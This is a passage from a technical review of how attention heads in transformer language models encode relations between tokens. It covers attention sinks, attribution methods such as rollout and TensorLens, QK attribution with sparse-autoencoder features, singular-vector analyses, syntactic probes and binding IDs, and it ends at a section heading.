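If three tokens all score 3, their weights now sum to 0.98, but if they all score −3, the weights sum to 0.13, so the head can output almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that this change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. With ordinary softmax, a head can get a similar result by attending to the kind of default token that Elhage and colleagues noticed, whose value vector is small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token as this kind of default. The first token suits the role because every later token can attend to it and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes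 of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never brings it information from any other token.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a model with softmax attention needs an attention sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put a fair amount of weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, it would have to map those tokens to values near zero to output zero there. It then couldn't compute their average at the trigger, because it would have erased the differences between them. So it must put nearly all the weight on the first token, which carries no content and serves as the sink. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some position. Attention that replaces softmax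 with a function whose weights need not sum to one can solve the same task without a sink.

The task is artificial, but some real heads behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B whose attention patterns vary on computer code, but which attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Someone who examined this head only on Wikipedia text would conclude that it does nothing.

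Barbero and colleagues propose that having so many idle heads is useful because it limits mixing between tokens. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike, so a deep model that mixed everything at every layer would lose the differences between tokens. When they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, for example "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further to other positions if the beginning-of-text marker was removed. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks barely appeared with 128-token texts and became common with longer ones, as their explanation predicts. This is better evidence than the trend in the Llama models, which differ in more than size.

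A head with a sink isn't always idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms behind sinks in vision transformers, where tokens are patches of an image. In some heads, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head wrote almost nothing. In others, mostly in deeper layers, the vector had a normal length, and the head wrote nearly the same vector at every position. These heads seem to distribute shared information.

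Experiments that set the sink's value to zero supported the distinction. This made little difference to the first kind but changed the model's final representations for the second. It is less clear whether language models use both kinds to the same extent. Clark and colleagues doubted the second reading for BERT's separator token, because heads at that token attended almost entirely to separators and so could collect little from the rest of the text.

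Researchers who want to read relations from weights therefore usually leave the sink out. But if a head gives the first token 0.97 and two other words 0.02 and 0.01, the word with 0.02 then becomes the most attended, even though the head may not have detected any relation. Vig and Belinkov's measure limits this problem, because such a row contributes only 0.03 to the total. A method that counts the most attended word in every row treats it as equal to a row where the head is fully active. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a related effect in a theoretical model, where the heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. Even a clear preference in the weights may be a by-product of normalisation.

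### Correcting and combining the weights

In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction that deals with idle heads. Like the measure that Elhage and colleagues later preferred, it multiplies each weight by the length of a vector, but it takes the vector after the output matrix:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and its vector a length of 0.1, its contribution is 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, so it ranks above the sink despite its lower weight. Multiplying weight by length filters out most idle sinks but keeps the ones that distribute information. The product leaves out direction, so two large contributions that cancel each other out both look important, and it still describes one head at a time.

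Relations can also run through several layers. If "Aunt" gives "Sally" a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and "Sally" gave an earlier word 0.6 in the first, then 0.3 of the weight at "Aunt" leads back to the earlier word. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, also from 2020, generalises this calculation. As Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, describe it, the method averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one table $\bar{A}$, and then multiplies the tables of all $N$ layers:

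$$\text{rollout} = \bar{A}^{(N)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}\, \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Averaging the heads can hide a specialised one. If one of twelve heads gives a word 0.9 and the others give it nothing, the word's average is 0.075. Attention sinks probably make the result worse in language models. The first token can only attend to itself, so any weight that reaches it in the product stays there. If every later token gives it 60% of its weight in each of five layers, only about 1% of the total is left for all the other tokens. Later methods added the residual connections, layer normalisation and the MLPs to the calculation one after another, mostly by changing the table for each layer.

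TensorLens includes all of these parts at once. A single table of weights cannot do this, because attention mixes information between positions while MLPs mix the entries of the vector at one position. Atad and colleagues use a matrix for every pair of positions instead. If $x_j$ is the input vector at position $j$ and $y_i$ the final vector at position $i$, then, leaving out bias terms,

$$y_i = \sum_j \mathcal{T}_{ij}\, x_j$$

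To obtain the matrices $\mathcal{T}_{ij}$, they run the model on a text and hold fixed whatever makes each part nonlinear. Attention becomes linear once its weights are fixed, as in the frozen-pattern method of Elhage and colleagues. Layer normalisation becomes linear once the amount of rescaling is fixed. For the MLP's activation function, they record the ratio of output to input, so if the function turns 2 into 1.9, they replace it with multiplication by 0.95. They then multiply the pieces together. The result reproduces the model's output on that text exactly, but a different text needs new matrices.

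For a text of 128 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, the full set of matrices has about 9.7 billion numbers. Atad and colleagues reduce each matrix to one number, either by taking its size or by calculating $y_i^\top \mathcal{T}_{ij}\, x_j$. Summed over all input positions, these products equal the squared length of $y_i$, so each product can serve as one input token's contribution to the output.

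They tested the resulting scores by masking up to 30% of the tokens in a text, starting with those that a method ranked highest, and measuring how far the model's final vector moved. Masking tokens in the order of a better ranking should move it further. On film reviews with BERT, TensorLens scored 0.158, and every method without tensors scored below 0.09. TensorLens also did best on image models, on the newer ModernBERT and on a small Gemma 3 model trained to judge reviews.

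TensorLens's advantage mostly disappears on models that predict the next token. On Microsoft's Phi-1.5, its best version scored 0.892, while two simpler methods that average value-weighted attention over all heads and layers scored 0.905 and 0.934. On Pythia-1B, the best version of TensorLens and the best simple method both scored 3.708. Plain rollout scored 0.306 on that model, far below the 3.483 from averaging all the attention patterns. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mainly on nearby tokens, which would make this test less informative.

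They also tested whether the matrices capture factual relations, such as the one between "teacher" and "school" in "A teacher typically works at a school". They averaged the matrices from three examples of a relation in Pythia-1B and applied the average to new words. On most relations, the result matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier linear method's did, although they ran the earlier method on input embeddings rather than on the vectors from inside the model that it was designed for. For relations such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods performed close to chance.

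TensorLens still does not explain why the attention weights have the values they do, since it copies them from the model's run on the text. In the three-token example with values 10, 4 and 0, the head's output was about 8.3. Suppose a small change to the word "sad" raises its score from 0 to 2 but leaves its value at 4. The real head now gives "Sally" and "sad" weights of 0.47 each, and its output falls to 6.6. A linear operator built from the original text keeps the old weights and still predicts 8.3, because it does not contain the match between the query at "Aunt" and the key at "sad", where the change happened.

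## The view that relations are matches between features

Other researchers start from the match between query and key, which TensorLens leaves out. They hold that a head attends from one token to another because a property at the first matches a property at the second. On this view, the relation is between the properties, and the words matter only because they have those properties. For example, a head might respond to names of aunts and uncles, such as "Sally" in one text and "Bob" in another. A list of word pairs would need an entry for each name, whereas a description by properties, if correct, also covers untested names.

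### Breaking a score into pairs of features

The attention score suits this approach because it is linear in each of the two residual vectors as long as the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use an SAE to rewrite both vectors as features plus an error. They also include a constant vector $b$, the bias, which the SAE adds at every token:

$$x_i = \sum_f z_f^{(i)} u_f + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g z_g^{(j)} u_g + b + e_j$$

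With $W$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_j = \sum_{f,g} z_f^{(i)} z_g^{(j)}\,(u_f^\top W u_g) \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or an error}$$

Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. If 50 features are active at each token, there are 2,500 pairs of features and 204 more terms that involve a bias or an error. They sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest ones.

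The factor $u_f^\top W u_g$ depends only on the model's weights and the SAE's dictionary, so it is the same in every text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls this factor, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention potential of a pair of features. The strengths $z$ depend on the text. A head can have a high potential for two features that rarely occur together.

In this small example with invented numbers, a head reads from "Mary" to "Sue" in a text about Aunt Mary Sue. Two features are active at each token, with their strengths in brackets. Each cell is the product of its two features' strengths and the pair's potential (without the $\sqrt{d}$).

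| Query feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (2) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 2 × 1.0 = 4.0 | 2 × 1 × (−0.1) = −0.2 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The four pairs add up to 5.6, and two of them contribute nearly all of it. Neither row of the table is a multiple of the other, as one would be if the head had only one match. The table therefore has rank two, and the head combines two matches that can work independently. Removing the key-side feature "name of an aunt or uncle" deletes the right-hand column and lowers the sum to 4.3.

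The terms add up to the exact score with any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because the error terms include whatever the features miss. So the exact sum is not evidence that the features are the right ones. Better evidence would be that a few pairs with accurate labels account for most of the score, and that changing those features changes what the model does.

### Induction in terms of features

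Chris Olah, who worked on the 2021 framework with Elhage, restated it in these terms in the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic compares the series to informal remarks at a lab meeting. For any feature X, Olah writes prev(X) for a feature meaning that the previous token had X, and say(X) for one that makes the model produce something with X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), and a copying head turns X into say(X).

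An induction head copies in the same way, and its QK circuit matches X at the reading token with prev(X) at the token it reads. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the second "Aunt" has the feature "Aunt", and "Sally" has the feature prev("Aunt"). Olah also expects a match that uses more context. If the word before the reading token is Y, a token with Y two places back should get a higher score. For example, if both mentions of "Aunt" follow "visiting", the score of "Sally" should rise.

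Olah's restatement also explains a test from 2021, when researchers could not yet extract features. Elhage and colleagues took the matrix that maps input tokens to output token scores through a head's OV circuit, and treated positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. If a head turns every X into say(X), the matrix is roughly diagonal with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive. The test uses token embeddings as a rough substitute for features, which Olah considers most reasonable in small models.

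### Matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A breakdown of scores is useful only for heads that matter to the answer. To find them, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head $h$ contributes to the effect of a feature $f$ at position $j$ on a feature $g$ at position $i$, one layer later:

$$\text{contribution of head } h = z_f^{(j)}\, z_g^{(i)}\,\big(u_g^\top W_O^h W_V^h u_f\big)\,A_{ij}^h$$

They trained an SAE for every layer so that a path from one feature to the next passes through at most one attention layer. If a path crossed several, the number of possible chains of heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from.

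On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally" matched features as well as adjacent positions. Their scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work. Position probably matters when a text has several titled names, because each name should attend to the nearest title.

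The later heads, which match names of aunts and uncles, bring "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues had to remove the features for such names from the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads at once to stop the induction. The experiment is evidence that the heads depend on this match as a group, but it does not show that any single head does.

When the text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". The feature "Mary" on the query side matches the feature "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, which is literal induction in Olah's sense. Features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. Pairs that mix the two kinds of feature contribute little, so the table of pairs has a rank of at least two, as in the invented example. Kamath and colleagues call even this description "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other pairs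 also contribute.

Anthropic's researchers had suspected that the French sentence about the opposite of "petit" involved "opposite heads", which reverse the meaning of whatever they read. The QK attributions suggest a mixture of at least two mechanisms. The attributions include "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect compared with weakening the "opposite" features.

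Another prompt asks for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". In one group, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the other group, these effects are reversed. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this.

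The same heads separate "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacts with the "5" or the "6", with opposite signs in the two groups. The relation common to these heads across both prompts is whether two things fit, which nobody could tell from the words "banana" and "5".

### The "correct answer" feature

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that select "B" match a query-side feature with "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Luger and colleagues label the query-side feature "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so these heads favour correct answers in any text, and more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature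 on option B and added it to A or C, and report that these tests confirmed the mechanism.

The match explains how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how the model marks it. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features partly to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the wording of the question, but could not trace the rest because of error terms.

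The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this cannot be the only mechanism. If the options come before the question, their tokens contain no information about the question, so no feature on them can mark the right one. Yet Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. In three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question type, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right letter in both orders. The post infers that "correct answer" features are not the main mechanism in either order.

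The argument about word order is sound, but the inference from shared heads is weaker, because one head can use different matches in different texts. The post acknowledges that a "correct answer" mechanism might run through the same heads. Franco and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one in which Mary hands John some milk. The same head attends to the recipient's name whether it comes first or second. When the recipient comes second, as Kelly does in "Jack and Kelly", the head responds to a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general signs of repetition and parallel structure.

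Evidence also suggests that multiple choice involves more than one relation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) rearranged the letters and contents of the options, and the results suggest that a model first selects the content of the answer and then connects it to a letter. A "correct answer" feature could serve the first step, but the second requires a relation between each option and its own letter.

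### Matches that lower a score

Because QK attribution explains scores but not the competition between tokens, researchers still have to find inhibitory effects by hand. Purvi Goel and colleagues describe one in the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

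The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, and it still matched the query. But features for harmful content on the key side now lowered the scores by interacting negatively with a query-side feature for declining a request and offering an alternative. To judge the size of this effect, Goel and colleagues computed the interaction for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. The harmful-content pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average.

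Weakening the query-side feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and doing so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. On the key side, weakening the harm-related features on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, perhaps because the model spreads that information over more features and layers. Someone who listed only the largest positive terms would have seen a normal "correct answer" match and missed the reason for the failure.

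### Choosing the feature in advance

QK attribution takes its features from an SAE, so it can only find matches between features that the SAE has learned. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do not use an SAE in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They first choose a property, then look for the directions in which a head encodes it.

For each query $q$ they take two keys. The key $k_+$ shares the chosen property with the query and $k_-$ does not, while other properties stay the same. They then subtract two averages:

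$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

Each average is a table of products between every entry of the query and every entry of the key. (Lee and colleagues call them covariances loosely, since they do not subtract the means.) Suppose a query has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the first one encodes the chosen property. Let $k_+$ equal the query, and let $k_-$ differ from it only in the sign of the first entry. Then

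$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second property contributes equally to both averages and cancels. What remains has rank one and points along the first entry.

In real heads, a property may lie in any direction and take up several dimensions. Lee and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of paired directions, one in query space and one in key space. The directions within each space are perpendicular, and each pair has a strength called its singular value. Lee and colleagues estimate the property's rank as the number of pairs needed to reach 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

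Lee and colleagues tested the method on a small attention head trained for an artificial task. The head receives 16 vectors, each of which carries a label and two hidden properties. Another vector carries the same hidden properties as one of the 16, but in different directions, and the head has to output the label of the matching vector. Because the researchers built the data, they knew the true ranks of both properties. The method recovered these ranks as long as their sum did not exceed the head's number of dimensions. For example, a head with 8 dimensions has room for ranks of 3 and 4, but not 5 and 6. Without enough room, the head packed the properties into shared directions, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks.

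Lee and colleagues also tested the recovered directions with an intervention. They took the keys of the correct token and another token, and swapped the parts that lay in these directions. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other token. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention.

Even in the successful cases, the researcher's choice of property shapes the result. Lee and colleagues defined each hidden property as a group of several independent numbers, but the trained head treated each number as a separate component. They could see this only because they knew how the data encoded the properties, which nobody knows for a language model. They stress that their features are "human-defined" and may differ from the units the model uses.

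One study examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the members of a category from a list, such as the fruits. In Llama, each of five categories gave a matrix of rank one, and queries for a category lined up with keys of the same category. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys between items from different categories, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much more attention than swapping a random five-dimensional part. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads probably use other properties too.

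They also tested heads that the model uses to answer questions such as which box the jam is in. The position of the jam in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word "jam", which took up nine or ten, both helped these heads find the right box. Exchanging both moved most of the attention. Lee and colleagues then split each score into a part due to position, a part due to identity and a remainder that neither explains. Where the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which property they subtract first.

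Another weakness is that the method's results can change even when the scores do not. Rewriting the query and key matrices with an invertible matrix $R$ preserves every score but turns $\Delta C$ into $R\,\Delta C\,R^{-1}$. The exact rank stays the same, but the singular directions, their relative strengths and the number of pairs that reach 99% can change. Rotary encoding restricts the choice of $R$ in Llama and Qwen but still leaves some freedom.

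### Features in a head's own weights

Researchers can avoid both the SAE and the choice of a property by decomposing the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ itself:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot a_k)(b_k\cdot x_j)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the paired directions, called singular vectors, and $\sigma_k$ is their strength. Each query direction now interacts with only one key direction, so a head with 64-entry queries has at most 64 terms, compared with the thousands of pairs in a QK attribution. The matrix $R$ has no effect on this decomposition.

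Every matrix has singular vectors, even a random one, so we need a reason to think that they correspond to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for evidence in a small model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained its head to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the reading token and another at the token it read. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features.

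They also proved a result for this kind of task. If $p$ and $r$ are the directions of the two features, training leads to a matrix of rank one with

$$a_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}\,p, \qquad b_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}\,r$$

The matrices $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features on each side are spread across directions. If they are spread evenly, the singular vectors match the features exactly. If many features crowd into some directions, the singular vectors tilt away from them. The features that SAEs find in GPT-2 are spread unevenly. When the three researchers gave their small model similarly uneven features, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

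Perpendicularity is a harder condition to meet, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and features need not be. In the small model, the features that the head used became perpendicular during training, which reduces interference between them. Alignment also held in a larger version with 20 pairs of features. When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, some features had to share singular vectors.

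Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the paper tests the match indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum should explain how far an attended token's score exceeds the average score of the others. In Pythia-160M, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, the relevant heads typically needed only one to four terms by the end of training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values. The largest terms often belonged to some of the weakest singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the result. However, the test covers only heads chosen for one task, and even when a score depends on few directions, those directions may not mean anything to a person.

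The tracing method of Franco and colleagues also relies on singular vectors. Each signal is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one singular vector. When a judge model tried to recognise strong signals from the descriptions, its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 Small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B. The comparable figure for SAE features was 0.76. A gap is not surprising, because SAE training aims to separate features. The largest model had the lowest score, but three models from different families are too few to show that size is the cause.

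Some individual results are easy to follow. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". An MLP adds a feature at the final "is". A later attention head matches this feature with geographic associations at "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the end of the prompt. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports that different singular directions within a single head have separate functions, such as marking important entities or responding to the start of a sequence.

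*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also works from the weights but divides the query and key matrices into different parts, called subcomponents. In one example, a head attends from a "v" back to an opening angle bracket. Two of the active key subcomponents respond to several types of opening bracket and to other delimiters, such as opening quotation marks. One of the active query subcomponents seems to depend partly on information about a closing bracket that attention in an earlier layer had moved to the "v".

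## The view that relations are stored in the token representations

According to a third view, the relations that matter are stored in the token vectors. Earlier layers have often written relevant information into these vectors before a head matches a query with a key. For example, they mark option B as the correct answer before any head selects it, and they record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". On this view, attention moves information into and out of the vectors, and attention patterns show only that movement. Someone who had the vectors but no attention weights should then be able to work out which words belong together, and how.

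Researchers test this view with probes, which are small models, often a single matrix, trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the property in a simple form, but the network may not use it.

### Grammar as distance and direction

The grammatical dependencies in a sentence form a tree, with one edge for each pair of linked words. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", "cats" is one edge from "chase", although two words stand between them. "Cities" is two edges from "chase", although the two words are neighbours. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that turns these tree distances into distances between word vectors:

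$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of edges between words } i \text{ and } j$$

They trained $B$ on newspaper sentences with known trees, then applied it to new sentences. Squared distances worked better than plain ones. Squared distances can fit a tree exactly. If every edge is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras two words $k$ edges apart have a squared distance of $k$.

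Hewitt and Manning rebuilt each tree by connecting all the words with the smallest total distance. With vectors from BERT-large, this got 82.5% of the edges right, compared with 48.9% for linking each word to the next one. Word embeddings passed through a recurrent network with random weights got 59.8%, so the probe could not simply learn grammar from any vectors that identify the words. The probe needed only 64 to 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions.

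Distances alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) therefore also used the direction of the difference $B(h_i - h_j)$. They trained their "polar probe" to make the differences for any two subject–verb pairs point the same way, and the differences for a subject–verb pair and an object–verb pair perpendicular. The sign of the difference shows which of the two words depends on the other.

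One test measured how reliably two relations of the same type were more alike in direction than two of different types. The polar probe scored 95% and Hewitt and Manning's probe 74%, where chance is 50%. When the edge, its direction and its type all had to be right, the polar probe scored 70.2% with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B.

Without a probe, the raw vectors scored 80% on the comparison of directions. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect this is because words of the same part of speech lie close together. The difference between a verb and a noun would then point in roughly the same direction whether or not the two words are related, so some of the polar probe's success may reflect word classes rather than relations.

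*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found other weaknesses by testing both probes on specially built sentences, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Once the subject and verb were three words apart, accuracy on the link between them fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and most of its trees were wrong. The probes may have learned to favour links between nearby words because most links in their training sentences are short, or the language models may represent such sentences poorly. Both probes still did far better than a rule based on word distance.

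In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested syntactic probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of "Jabberwocky". The share of edges placed correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one probe, and BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53% for one probe. On ordinary text, the probes had probably benefited from the meanings of the words. For example, someone who knows about cats and mice can guess which one chases the other without using the syntax.

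These studies show that much of the syntax tree can be recovered from the vectors. They leave open whether the model uses this information, because none of them changed the vectors to see if its handling of grammar suffered.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) did intervene on the representations, in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, but they studied relations of meaning. Their texts describe small scenes, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between decoded and true values was about 0.8 for distances and 0.5 to 0.7 for types of relation. Adding a relation's direction to the vector at the correct answer made that answer more likely, and subtracting it made the answer less likely. They did not test random directions of the same length, so it is hard to tell how much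 of the effect is specific to the relation. The model also tended to answer worse when the probe decoded the type of a relation incorrectly, but not when it decoded the distances incorrectly. The evidence that the model uses this information is therefore better for direction than for distance.

### Labels that bind two words

"The box holds the key, the cup holds the coin" pairs things that no training text need ever have paired. Whatever links "key" to "box" must be in the activations, because the weights cannot contain it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

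$$h_{\text{box}} = f(\text{box}) + b_1, \quad h_{\text{key}} = g(\text{key}) + a_1, \qquad h_{\text{cup}} = f(\text{cup}) + b_2, \quad h_{\text{coin}} = g(\text{coin}) + a_2$$

To answer a question about the cup, the model retrieves the item whose label has the same number as the label at "cup".

They tested this on LLaMA-30B with short texts, such as one in which Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference $a_2 - a_1$ between the labels of the second and the first country by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should swap the labels without changing the countries. If the proposal is right, the model should place Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

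| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, using a random vector of equal length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The recovery in the fourth row is the most informative result, because if each swap had only damaged the vectors, two swaps would have done more harm than one.

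Labels from one task often work in another. In a test with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in the task about capitals with labels from questions about coloured shapes. The model's accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own labels and 0.31 for random vectors. They also found one question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

The answers barely changed when the researchers altered the position encoding so that the two people, or the two countries, swapped places. But the labels seem to contain order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a subspace that mainly encodes whether an entity came first, second or third, and intervening on it changed the binding. The two findings are compatible if the model writes the order number into the token's vector early on and the number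 stays there when researchers later change the token's position. Contrastive covariances recovered the jam's place in the list from queries and keys, and this looks like the same kind of information.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether an order number is enough when a text contains up to 20 groups of entities. They ran a model on two texts and copied the residual vector at the last token of the second text into the run on the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The first text might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second might be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. Without the copied vector, the model answers "tea". With it, the answer depends on what the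 vector contains:

- If it contains an order number, the answer becomes "jam", because Ann came second in the second text and "jam" is in the second group of the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism.
- If it contains the name in the question, the answer becomes "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer's own token, the answer becomes "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

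A pointer is useful because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot include anything about "tea", so the model cannot answer a question about who loves tea by matching "tea" to that vector. It can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", pick it up from there when "tea" recurs in the question, and follow it back to "Tim". To check that the copied vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. The model did not output "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

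With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answers of Gemma-2 2B when the order number pointed to the first or last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated one, which suggests that the mechanism locates middle groups only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate by picking out single groups. In tests on two models with every list length from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism got weaker in the middle as the list grew. Probes also distinguished the middle groups less accurately in longer lists. The main pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

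Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the combination as a formula. If the copied vector points to group $i_P$ by position, $i_L$ by name and $i_R$ by pointer, the score of the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve's width $\sigma$ and the two weights on the right vary with the place in the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's, where 1 means identical probabilities. An exact order number alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely, but this is a harsh version of the older account because it allows no near misses. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the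 group the question asked for.

They also blocked individual attention paths, and the results fit the idea that attention carries information between tokens. In layers 11 to 16, blocking the last token's attention to the entity named in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. On questions that need the pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence.

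### Facts learned in training

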